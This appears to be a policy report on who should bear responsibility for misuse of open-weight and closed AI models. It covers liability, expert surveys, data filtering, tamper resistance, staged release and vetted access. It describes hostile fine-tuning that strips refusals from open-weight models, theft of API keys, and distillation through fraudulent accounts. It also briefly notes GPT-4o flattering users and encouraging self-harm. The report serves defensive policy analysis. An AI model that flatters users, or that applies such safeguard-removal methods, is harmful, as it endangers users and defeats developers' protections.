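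Dividing the damages fairly can also weaken the incentive to prevent harm. Suppose a safety check costs the developer $1 million and would reduce the expected damage from attacks by $3 million. A developer that had to pay for all the damage would run the check. If a court split the damages equally among four companies, the check would save the developer only $750,000, so it would skip it. More generally, a company that pays a share *s* of the damage gains from a precaution costing *c* only if

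*c* < *s* × (reduction in expected damage).

When two or more companies split the damages, each pays only part of them and so has a reason to skip some precautions that would be worth taking. Making one company pay everything doesn't solve this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that if a party could reduce the harm but isn't liable for it, that party has a reason to invest too little in prevention.

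One solution is to assign each party a specific precaution and penalise it for failing to take it, whatever the others did. Neither a developer that skipped a test nor a cloud company that ignored an obvious attack could then excuse itself by pointing to the other. This requires someone to write the list of precautions. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls for those who fine-tune, host or redeploy a model to have their own internal controls, in addition to the developer's. But it leaves open who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes after release, as happened in the example.

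### What cloud computing's "shared responsibility" can settle

Cloud companies already divide duties with their customers under what they call the shared responsibility model. The more of the system a customer takes over, the more duties it has. When a company rents a bare virtual server, the cloud provider guards the building and maintains the hardware, but the company must patch the operating system, set up the firewall and protect its own data. If it rents a platform for running its programs, the provider patches the operating system too. If it buys a finished application, such as email, it manages little beyond its accounts, settings and data.

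The same logic gives a plausible division for AI:

| Layer | Closed model through an API | Open-weight model that a host runs | Downloaded weights on a rented server | Downloaded weights on the user's machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips and buildings | Lab or its cloud supplier | Host or its cloud supplier | Cloud company | User |
| Updating or replacing the model | Lab | Host | User | User |
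| Filters and logs of requests | Lab | Host | User | User |
| Data and tools the model can reach | Customer | Customer | User | User |

Assigning the duty based on control over a model's use works well for a host that runs open-weight models for paying customers. Like a closed lab, the host can see requests and cut a customer off, so it can reasonably take on similar duties. This basis works less well once somebody downloads the weights.

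In ordinary cloud computing, a careless customer mostly harms itself and the people whose data it holds, so it has good reasons to do its share of the security work. In the example, the user is the attacker, and the third column of the table makes that user responsible for the filters, the logs and the choice of model. A criminal will not carry out any of these duties. A cloud company and its customer also have a contract that divides the work between them, whereas a developer may not know who downloaded its file. A cloud provider can fix a flaw in its own layer for everyone at once, but a developer can't do this for weights that people have already downloaded.

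Even honest users who download a model may not be able to control it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register of who holds each layer of an AI system, and adds that recording a downstream company as the system's owner does not by itself make it responsible for layers it cannot control. For example, a hospital that downloads a model may be free to retrain it, but probably lacks the staff to find a dangerous behaviour hidden in the weights. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that software providers have sometimes shifted risk management onto end users, which can undermine it when those users lack practical control. So the developer should probably remain responsible for what it trained into the model, and the user for how it configures and uses the model. This division is fair between two honest companies, but it does very little about deliberate attacks.

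### How 272 experts assigned responsibility

The largest attempt to find out what specialists think is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study led by researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds, and between rounds they see the group's anonymous answers and reasons and can change their own. This one ran three rounds between September and November 2025, with 272 participants from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. The participants rated 24 risks, but each expert rated responsibility only for the risks they claimed to know about. For example, 84 experts claimed expertise in cyberattacks and weapons, and 120 in dangerous AI capabilities.

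For each risk, the experts scored seven types of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). An answer counted as a consensus only if at least 90% of the experts were within one point of the median.

| Actor | Typical median responsibility across the risks |
| --- | --- |
| Developers of general-purpose models | 4–5 |
| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | 4–5 |
| AI users | At most moderate |
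| People whom AI affects indirectly | 2–3 |

The experts reached a consensus that general-purpose developers are highly responsible for most risks, particularly those involving malicious use. They thought that users and the wider public were the most vulnerable to AI risks and that infrastructure providers, which include cloud companies, were the least vulnerable. The study's discussion is inconsistent about how responsible infrastructure providers are, describing their rating as comparatively low in one place and as moderate to high across many risks in another.

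In the written comments, one expert on cyberattacks held that responsibility follows control and the ability to fix the problem, and therefore put deployers first, because they manage the keys, the networks and the response to incidents. This makes sense when the deployer is a bank running an AI system, but in the water company example the deployer is the attacker. Another expert, writing about discrimination, compared general-purpose AI to a knife and argued that if manufacturers had to answer for stabbings, they would make blunt knives, and determined criminals would use clubs. A third, writing about fraud, objected to rating governments at all. This expert thought that calling governments responsible for AI risks is like calling judges responsible for crimes, and that a government's real job is to make somebody else act.

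The study leaves an important gap on how to divide the work of slowing diffusion. Its category for general-purpose developers covers both open-weight developers and closed labs, so the category's high rating doesn't show how the two should share the burden. Infrastructure providers include suppliers of both data and computing power, which the study acknowledges have different responsibilities. Sites such as Hugging Face have no category of their own. People who modify models don't fit neatly either, because the study defines users as people who don't significantly change the system.

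The rating also merges three questions: who can address a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. A score of 5 for governments could mean that they have the best tools or that protecting the public is their job. The experts did not rate how well particular measures work or what they cost, so the results can't identify the least-cost avoider. More data would not settle every disagreement either. The researchers describe disputes over responsibility as largely normative, depending for instance on how much weight someone gives to distant causes compared with immediate ones.

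Developers and governments received the highest ratings, but of the 227 participants who gave their type of employer, only nine worked at frontier AI companies and 12 in government, while 102 worked at universities. The ratings may still be right, and developers would have had an obvious reason to rate themselves lower. But the result is better read as what mostly outside specialists expect of developers and governments than as an agreed division of labour. The researchers conclude that primary responsibility should stay with those two groups, with the other actors adding further layers of defence.

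### What the parties propose

Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* gives the most detailed division of duties by role. The Partnership, a non-profit founded by large technology companies, drew up the document after a workshop with GitHub in April 2024. It lists 15 measures to prevent, detect or respond to harm from open models, with one or more lead actors for each. The original developers lead or share the lead on 12 of the 15, from filtering training data to staged release. Application developers do so on six and hosting services on five. Those who modify models lead on only one, safety measures for specific uses, but have a supporting role in seven more.

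Developers dominate the list because most of its preventive measures must be taken before release. Hosting services have a lead part in all three measures for responding to harm. The Partnership also separates reckless use from deliberate misuse. Better documentation can help a careless company that builds on a model, but someone who sets out to remove the safeguards will ignore it. For deliberate misuse, the Partnership also recommends public safety measures, such as biosecurity protocols. The list records initial views from one workshop and is not binding.

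Buytaert also wants rules at each point of control. Model creators would be responsible for testing and release decisions, distributors for the origin and integrity of files, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this to road safety, where manufacturers certify their cars, drivers need licences, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. He would let a government block a release only if the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than it is with existing tools, and if blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. He counts mass casualties or something comparable as catastrophic, but not ordinary fraud. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached that threshold, though he expected one to.

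In the water company example, the attacker both builds the product and uses it, so half of the duties Buytaert lists would fall on someone certain to ignore them. His comparison with bars suggests giving cloud companies a duty too, since one that keeps serving a customer who is visibly attacking other networks resembles a bartender who keeps serving a drunk customer. However, his list doesn't mention companies that rent out servers.

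The dispute became much more public that month, after reports that American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter urging policymakers not to restrict open weights prematurely. Signatories of the original version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), included Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, IBM and Hugging Face, but not OpenAI, Google, Amazon or Anthropic. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, leaving Anthropic the only frontier lab to decline. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories on 2 August and credited Microsoft with shepherding the letter. Microsoft's later copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), put the total at more than 270 the next day. The signatories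 then included Amazon and SpaceX, but not the Chinese developers Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argue that prohibition is the wrong response. They write that closed models can also fail or leak, that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure, and that open models let many more people find and repair weaknesses. They want governments to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and use targeted laws against the unlawful copying of closed models.

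The signatories also want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which would prevent governments from restricting useful models because of speculative fears. But by the time an attack demonstrates the harm, nobody can reverse the release. Pre-release testing could provide earlier evidence, if the signatories would accept a test result as a demonstration. The letter supports rigorous evaluation but doesn't specify who must carry it out or what should happen if a model fails.

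In a reply Anthropic published on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do little to prevent misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead asked for controls to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Amodei disputed the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily favours defenders, and wanted testing to settle such questions. He said testing would have to be global to be effective, and thought China might cooperate on preventing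 biological weapons out of self-interest.

### Does each party propose what suits its business?

Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, argues that everyone who commented on a ban on Chinese models had a business interest in preventing it. Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run their own models, and its largest customers among the closed labs are trying to depend on it less. Replit, which builds its products on other companies' models, gains from cheaper ones, and its president welcomed the pressure on prices. OpenAI may have worried about officials deciding which models it could sell. Weeks earlier, the government had effectively forced two of Anthropic's models off the market over security concerns.

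The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* made a similar charge against the companies that had not signed, arguing that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would gain most if Washington blocked their Chinese competitors. Two of the three signed within days, and OpenAI also publishes open-weight models, so a simple split between open and closed businesses doesn't explain their behaviour.

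Anthropic's position doesn't fully fit the charge either. Amodei opposed a ban, which would have removed cheap competitors. But limits on chips and distillation would slow many of the same competitors while costing Anthropic little. Mandatory testing would cost Anthropic more because it would apply to the company's own models, though a large lab can absorb the expense more easily than a small one. Buytaert warns that rules only the largest labs can satisfy could protect them from competition without making anyone safer. The exemption for less capable models partly addresses that concern, but it wouldn't help a small developer whose model is capable enough to need testing.

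The letter's signatories ask for less from themselves. They want governments to pay for computing power and shared datasets, which many of them, as startups, could use. Having an interest in a conclusion doesn't make it false, and the water company also has an interest in somebody else paying. But these interests help explain which duties the proposals leave out. Neither the letter nor Anthropic's reply gives a company that only rents out servers a specific duty to look for misuse, and the Partnership's list has no role for such a company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all signed the letter, and all three rent out servers on an enormous scale.

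## What can developers of open-weight models do before and at release?

Most proposals give the largest share of prevention to the developer that trains the model, but the developer loses nearly all of its influence when it publishes the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that it published in August 2025 and that people have since downloaded over 3 million times a month.

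Users can leave out any filters that come with the weights, and they can train away the model's refusals with little effort. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how, before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI made a copy that refused almost nothing and still did well on general science questions. Outsiders soon made similar copies, and *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) counts hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its guardrails. Fine-tuning on harmless material sometimes weakens refusals too, even when users don't intend it. A developer deciding whether to publish the weights therefore has to ask what the model could do without its refusals.

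### Testing what a hostile user could make of the model

Wallace and colleagues tried to answer this for gpt-oss by playing the attacker. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software and millions of dollars to spend on chips, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train it much further. They used specialist data and a web browser to make one copy as capable as they could in the biology relevant to creating threats. They trained another on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. Then they compared the copies with OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get from a closed model by tricking it.

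The biology copy beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse than o3 on the others. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On a set of outside tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser. The hacking copy barely improved on the original. Neither it nor o3 could complete any of five simulated network exercises without hints.

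On OpenAI's internal scale, a model rates "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in biology, chemistry or hacking, even after the hostile training. OpenAI then released the weights.

A real attacker might do better than the researchers, who had little training data, used simple tools and did not put back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. However, very few attackers have OpenAI's staff and software. A bigger problem is that better fine-tuning methods and better tools for running models will also work on weights that people downloaded years earlier, so a pass in August 2025 is evidence only about the methods and tools available then.

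Still, this is the most informative kind of test a developer can run before release, and it is rare. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight models from 2025, each from a different organisation, and found that only OpenAI reported tests of hostile modification. The other developers may have run such tests without reporting them. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of OpenAI's gpt-oss, and Özcan and colleagues point out that neither presented a comparable evaluation.

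### Marginal risk as a test for release

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. That is a question about marginal risk, the extra risk that a release adds to what people can already do with other models and tools:

marginal risk = risk if the developer publishes − risk if it does not.

OpenAI found that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add a little biological capability but would not advance the frontier much. If anything, their comparison overstated the risk gpt-oss added, because they gave hostile training to gpt-oss and not to its competitors. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it looks, because a capability is easier to take away when people reach it through o3 than when they have downloaded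 the model. OpenAI can monitor who uses o3, and can correct or withdraw it.

The argument for judging releases by marginal risk is that withholding a model that adds no risk deprives honest users and protects nobody. This standard also sensibly limits the harm a developer needs to consider. If publishing would cause extra expected harm *h* each month, and another developer will publish a comparable model in *m* months anyway, the marginal harm is roughly *h* × *m*. In the case of gpt-oss, another developer published a comparable model within weeks.

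But the baseline rises as more capable models are released. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a 100-point test of dangerous biology, and developers may publish any model that scores no more than four points above the best one already available. After ten releases, the best open model could score 80, even if every developer followed the rule. The rule also lets the least careful developer set the baseline, since one untested release makes every later model of similar ability look harmless. Something like this has happened in hacking. In the 2025 tests, gpt-oss did not complete any network unaided. By December 2026, an open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was completing simulated corporate networks in British government tests. The networks were different, but a developer measuring marginal risk today would start from a far more capable baseline.

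Wallace and colleagues warn about this and want developers to consider absolute risk as well. The simplest way to combine the two is to set a fixed ceiling on dangerous ability that no release may exceed, whatever others have published, and to judge models below it by their marginal risk. The ceiling would be worth little unless someone outside the company set it. OpenAI chose its own threshold, ran its own tests and made its own release decision, and nobody outside could overrule it.

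### Hardening a finished model

If a test goes badly, the developer could try to make the safeguards harder to remove. Researchers call this tamper resistance. They measure it by how much hostile fine-tuning it takes to bring back the unwanted behaviour, often counted in steps, each a single small update to the weights.

Most defences are applied to a finished model, and they have a poor record. Casper and colleagues note that inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when other researchers attack the same kind of defence, the best ones last only several hundred training steps. Inventors tend to test against the attacks they had in mind, while an attacker can keep changing the settings until something works.

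Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to standardise these comparisons in *TamperBench*. They tested 21 open-weight models, including several with published defences, and could undo the safeguards in every one while keeping the model useful. None of the defences they tested withstood the full set of attacks without making the model much worse at ordinary tasks. Most of the models were small, with at most 8 billion weights, but the few larger ones were no more resistant.

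The likely reason is that training a finished model to refuse, or to "unlearn" a subject, changes how it responds but leaves most of the underlying knowledge in the weights, so a little more training brings the capability back. Better methods may come, but for now a developer shouldn't treat this kind of defence as sufficient reason to publish a dangerous model.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

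A model that never learned a subject has no knowledge of it to recover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. The team came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK's AI Security Institute.

Their filter worked in two stages. A program first searched every document for terms common in writing about biological threats and kept the roughly 90% that contained fewer than two. A small language model then read the rest and rejected those that seemed to be about the unwanted subject. In the strictest version, the team skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list flagged, about 8% of the main training documents. The full two-stage filter used less than 1% as much computing as the training itself.

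The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but scored close to chance on some of the questions about threat-related biology. The researchers then fine-tuned them on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific papers, over about 10,000 steps. The models still lacked most of the knowledge that filtering had kept out, and they withstood more than ten times as much hostile training as the best earlier defences. Harmless fine-tuning didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly broke the defences the team had added to finished models for comparison.

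The attacks are cheaper than 10,000 steps might suggest. Each took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $136 at $4 per chip-hour. Anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more, so O'Brien and colleagues expect the difficulty to be finding good training material. Their own set of documents and test questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and it was a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous material. They admit that nobody has measured how much work an attacker would need to do to assemble a dangerous set.

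A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When the team gave their filtered models a biology abstract and a question about it, the models answered well. Adding a second defence, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics, stopped this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who already has the right document may not need the model. This is partly true, but a novice could still want help understanding a technical paper or choosing which of fifty papers matters. Casper and colleagues suspect that a model that lacks knowledge of a field would also be worse at searching for information about it, as people are, but they know of no test on large models.

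In other models, the results of filtering depend heavily on how thorough it is. OpenAI removed some hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found no clear difference in biology scores between gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training did not include this halving. The remaining data was evidently enough for gpt-oss to learn the subject. Developers have also filtered data for models that work on DNA and proteins instead of ordinary text. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open's developers left out many viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning Evo 2 on the missing genomes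 can restore some of the sensitive abilities. Nobody knows how good Evo 2 would have been without the filter, so it is hard to say how much the filter achieved.

The newest method also trains against the unwanted subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in. They removed the documents most related to medicine, which made up 20% of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They measured how much fine-tuning a model needed to predict medical research papers as well as an unfiltered model. At about 1 billion weights, a model that was only filtered needed 0.10 million tokens, while one that also had the extra steps needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. The ratio grew with model size, from about three at 113 million weights.

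However, 2.09 million tokens is only about a ten-thousandth of the text in the model's original training. A filter alone failed after 100,000 tokens here and withstood 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two teams measured different things. Learning to predict the wording of medical papers is probably much easier than learning to answer specialist questions about them. A figure for tamper resistance therefore means little unless the developer also says what the attacker had to recover, and a regulator should not accept a number of steps alone as proof of safety.

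### Which dangers filtering can reach

Filtering training data suits subjects that depend on specific facts from a fairly small set of documents, which makes biology a good candidate. It works badly for general tendencies such as abusive language, and hacking may be nearly as hard to filter. Repairing software and breaking into it both require a model to understand code, use a command line and persist with a long task. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss failed at hacking mostly because it managed time badly, used tools clumsily and gave up too early, and seldom because it lacked security knowledge. If that is typical, leaving out security manuals would do little to prevent hacking, and the model would get better at hacking whenever its developer made it better at ordinary programming.

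This limits how much open-weight developers can do about the spread of hacking capabilities, which is the best-measured part of the spread and the subject of the British estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag. Filtering training data is the most durable technical safeguard, but it probably works least well against hacking. It looks much more worthwhile in biology, where outside defences take years to build. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten developers and found that six mentioned choosing training data for safety, though Alibaba and Google gave the subject three sentences or fewer, and some of the others were describing later safety training.

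### Keeping dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Filtering has a commercial drawback. A developer that filters virology out of its training data has to train a second model for vaccine researchers, who want one with that knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes a filtered version for the public and a full version for trusted users, and suggests that the developer could make the full version by training the filtered one on the missing material.

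Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tried to get both versions from a single training run. Most of the team worked at the research company AE Studio, and two co-authors were at Anthropic. They added a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of a model. When the training text was about virology, the virology module always learned from it, but the shared part of the model learned from it only about half the time. The shared part always learned from ordinary text. The developer could then remove most of what the finished model had learned about viruses by deleting the virology module. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) had applied a related method to biology in a model trained on Wikipedia.

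Roland and colleagues built modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language in a model of 800 million weights. Deleting modules gave results close to those of separate filtered models, at a fifth of the training cost for five versions. To measure what remained, they calculated

compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to predict the text equally well ÷ that model's full training.

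A ratio of 1 means that the model has lost nothing, and 0 means that it is no better than an untrained one. The modules had a clear advantage when the researchers labelled only half of the training text by subject, as might happen with real internet text. The ratio for the deleted subjects was then 0.60, compared with 0.85 with ordinary filtering, because the modules had also absorbed much of the unlabelled material.

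A ratio of 0.60 means the model still has a good deal of the knowledge. The researchers think that most of what a small model learns about any subject is general language, which would explain why deletion removed more of the knowledge as they went from 50 million to 5 billion weights. However, they tested hostile retraining with only about half a million tokens, and they expect that someone with much more data would recover part of the deleted knowledge. They have not tried the method on a model near the frontier, or checked whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Their cybersecurity module learned from academic papers, while the shared part learned from a large collection of ordinary code. Deleting the module would remove knowledge of the papers but probably not much of the coding skill that makes a model good at breaking into computers.

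An open-weight developer could publish the shared part of a model and keep the sensitive modules on its own servers. It would then lose fewer customers by being cautious. No major developer is known to have released a model this way.

### Releasing in stages, or only to some people

A developer can also offer the model through an API for a few months before deciding whether to release the weights. During that time, it can see how people misuse the model and fix what it can. OpenAI did something similar in 2019 when it released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages. It published only a small version in February, citing fears of misuse. It then released larger versions, followed by the full one in November, after finding no strong evidence that people had misused the earlier releases.

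OpenAI held weights back again in July 2025, when it postponed gpt-oss for more safety tests. The two cases show that developers will sometimes delay a release for safety, but because both ended in publication, they are weaker evidence of what a developer would do if its tests went badly. A stage also has to last long enough for the developer to act on what testers find. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 a few days before Moonshot planned to publish it, which would have left little time to respond to an alarming result.

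*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers match openness to demonstrated safety. Most models would remain open to everyone. A model that exceeded a set level of danger but had clear scientific value would go only to researchers whose identity and purpose the developer had checked. The UK Biobank shares sensitive medical data this way. Others could work with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that lets them experiment without being able to copy the weights. The paper acknowledges that some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

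The two restricted tiers are not equally safe. Giving the file to approved researchers means trusting every one of them to keep it. If each of *n* recipients has a chance *q* of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If each recipient has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights, the chance of a leak is about 10% with 100 recipients and 63% with 1,000. The real odds are unknown, but Meta's first LLaMA model leaked within a week under a similar arrangement. Medical databases have the same weakness, though a leaked medical record doesn't give thousands of strangers a new ability. A sandbox avoids the problem as long as its servers are secure, so it is the better choice for a model that would be dangerous if leaked. It costs more to run because the developer has to pay for the chips and monitor the users.

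Casper and colleagues discuss some technical compromises. A developer could publish most of a model and keep a few layers on its own server, so that nobody else could run the model alone. But the two parts would have to exchange data for every word, which is slow, and attackers may be able to reconstruct a small missing part. A developer could also publish the weights in encrypted form, but current methods of computing on encrypted data can only handle models with tens of millions of weights. Neither approach is close to practical for a model with a trillion weights.

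### Licences bind people who obey them

Every open-weight developer can easily attach licence conditions to its model, but criminals will ignore them and armies may too. Meta's licence for Llama prohibits military use, yet Chinese military researchers allegedly built on the model, and a foreign army is unlikely to obey a court order to stop.

Tools for tracing models could help a developer discover a breach. Researchers can compare two models' weights to see whether one descends from the other, or hide an identifying mark in a model. Casper and colleagues report that the comparisons do not yet work well on models merged from several others, and that modifying a model can make its mark undetectable. These tools could still help a developer prove that a company is selling the developer's model without permission. They don't help with someone who runs a stolen or modified copy in private.

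Badly written licence terms can also do harm. Some large open-weight developers do not consistently promise not to act against good-faith safety researchers, and a few hinder testing with legal terms or technical obstacles. Such terms won't stop criminals, but they may stop university researchers whose lawyers insist on following them. A developer that wants its licence to improve safety should explicitly permit researchers to attack the model, and use the other terms to set conditions for large companies that host it.

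### What small developers and volunteers can afford

The measures differ greatly in cost, and publishers of open models differ greatly in what they can afford. Moonshot and Amazon can pay for nearly all of the measures. A university group or non-profit that trains its own model can pay for some. Many others only adapt an existing model, often alone and without pay. Volunteers also maintain much of the shared software that people use to train and run models.

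| Who | Can reasonably do | Usually can't do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large company | Hostile testing, filtering, staged release, sandbox access | Recall a published model |
| University or non-profit that trains models | Filtering, basic tests of safeguards, clear documentation | Expert testing of biological danger, long-term hosting |
| Small modifier | Check whether changes weakened refusals, describe them, choose not to publish | Filter the original training data |
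| Maintainer of shared tools | Make safety tests easy to run, fix security flaws | See or control who uses the tools |

Anyone who can afford to train a model can afford to filter its training data. The filtering run for *Deep Ignorance* took a day and a half on 80 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, which comes to under $9,000 at $3 an hour. EleutherAI developed the filters on chips donated by CoreWeave, a cloud company, and has published its code, which makes filtering cheaper for others. Mistakes can cost much more, because a developer may only discover a bad filter at the end of a long training run and then have to start again. EleutherAI did not publish the text that its filters removed, which seems right, since an attacker would want those documents and other projects need only the method.

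Testing is harder to do cheaply. The *TamperBench* software is free, and a small team can use it to measure how easily someone could remove its model's refusals, but it doesn't test whether the model would help someone make a weapon. For just one of its biology tests, OpenAI collected laboratory protocols from specialists with doctorates and had 12 experts answer the questions for comparison. A volunteer project can't do that, so a government institute or a richer developer would have to run such tests for it.

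Few volunteer projects would need to take on the costly duties yet. EleutherAI's 6.9-billion-weight models were weaker than other open models of their size, and the most capable open-weight models come from companies with large budgets. It makes sense to base these duties on a model's measured ability, so that they fall mainly on those companies. The developer's size would be a poor guide, because training gets cheaper every year and a small team may eventually build a dangerous model.

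A modifier's budget is an even worse guide to the danger, because someone with a few hundred dollars can start from one of the most capable open models in the world and keep nearly all of its ability. The modifier benefits from any filtering the original developer did on the training data, but can't do that filtering afterward. An honest modifier can test the model before and after the change and tell users if it has become less safe. Someone who strips out the refusals on purpose will skip that step, and sites that share models will then have to decide whether to carry the result.

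The case for imposing a duty is weakest for maintainers of shared tools. They don't hold the weights, they can't see what people do with the software, and anyone can delete a restriction from open code. They could still build a safety check into the normal fine-tuning process, so that a hospital or small business adapting a model would get a warning if fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals.

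## What can closed labs do to keep capabilities from leaking?

Closed labs can limit who uses their strongest models, stop customers from distilling them, guard the weights against theft and keep their training methods private. They usually reach a dangerous capability first, so they decide when outsiders can use it and when customers can start copying it. They have much less power over rivals working on the same problem, who depend on chips, staff and published research. Holding back a product slows those rivals only if they would have copied it.

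### Limiting who gets the strongest models

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations instead of putting it on sale. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and most of the others also build or maintain widely used software. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws, and Anthropic wanted people who could fix them to have it before attackers had anything similar. By June about 200 organisations had access.

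OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 and admits far more people. Individuals prove their identity to OpenAI, companies apply on behalf of their security teams, and researchers who need a model with fewer refusals apply separately. In April OpenAI said it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also offered the most thoroughly vetted users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses less security work.

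Anthropic chose organisations mainly for the software they maintain, which is good evidence that they have a use for the model but excludes a talented researcher who works alone. OpenAI's identity check lets that researcher in. With it, OpenAI knows whom to pursue after an attack but learns little about what the person intends, and the check fails if a criminal uses someone else's account.

Attackers can steal a customer's access to a closed model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, describes extortionists who stole companies' AI keys, the codes that identify a paying customer, from software vendors. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The risk grows with the number of organisations that have access, as it does when weights are shared among approved researchers. If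 each organisation had a 1% chance per year of losing a key to an attacker (an invented figure), the chance of at least one losing a key in a year would be about 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. A stolen key does less harm than leaked weights because the lab can cancel the key as soon as it notices the theft.

Restricting access also makes copying harder. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, although campaigns against its public models ran all summer. It could have missed some attempts, but unusual traffic should stand out more among 200 known customers than among millions. Even so, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on British hacking tests about five months after Mythos 5 appeared. Restricted access evidently gave defenders some months with a better tool than most attackers had, but it did not stop another developer from reaching the same level,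 apparently without copying Mythos.

Labs have a stronger reason to vet users in biology, because filters on individual requests work poorly there. Anthropic describes scientists who used Claude to design new toxins as possible medicines. Its biology filter let most of this work through, because Anthropic built it to keep novices away from known weapons and because a request for a new painkiller can look much like a request for a new poison. Anthropic concluded that it can safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only to users it has vetted.

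Labs have difficulty checking users who arrive through an intermediary. One platform gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't sell it. Some of them were at military institutions. The platform used a service that keeps no record of requests. Hospitals and banks want this for privacy, but it leaves a lab with little to investigate. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, and the operator returned within days. A later search of 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Stricter vetting would therefore mostly burden harmless researchers, as would blanket measures such as the American order that cut off foreign users in June 2026.

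### How a distillation campaign works

A lab that sells a model to the public has to let strangers collect the model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges, each consisting of one request and Claude's reply. A September report described larger campaigns and also accused Alibaba, Z.ai, Xiaomi and SenseTime.

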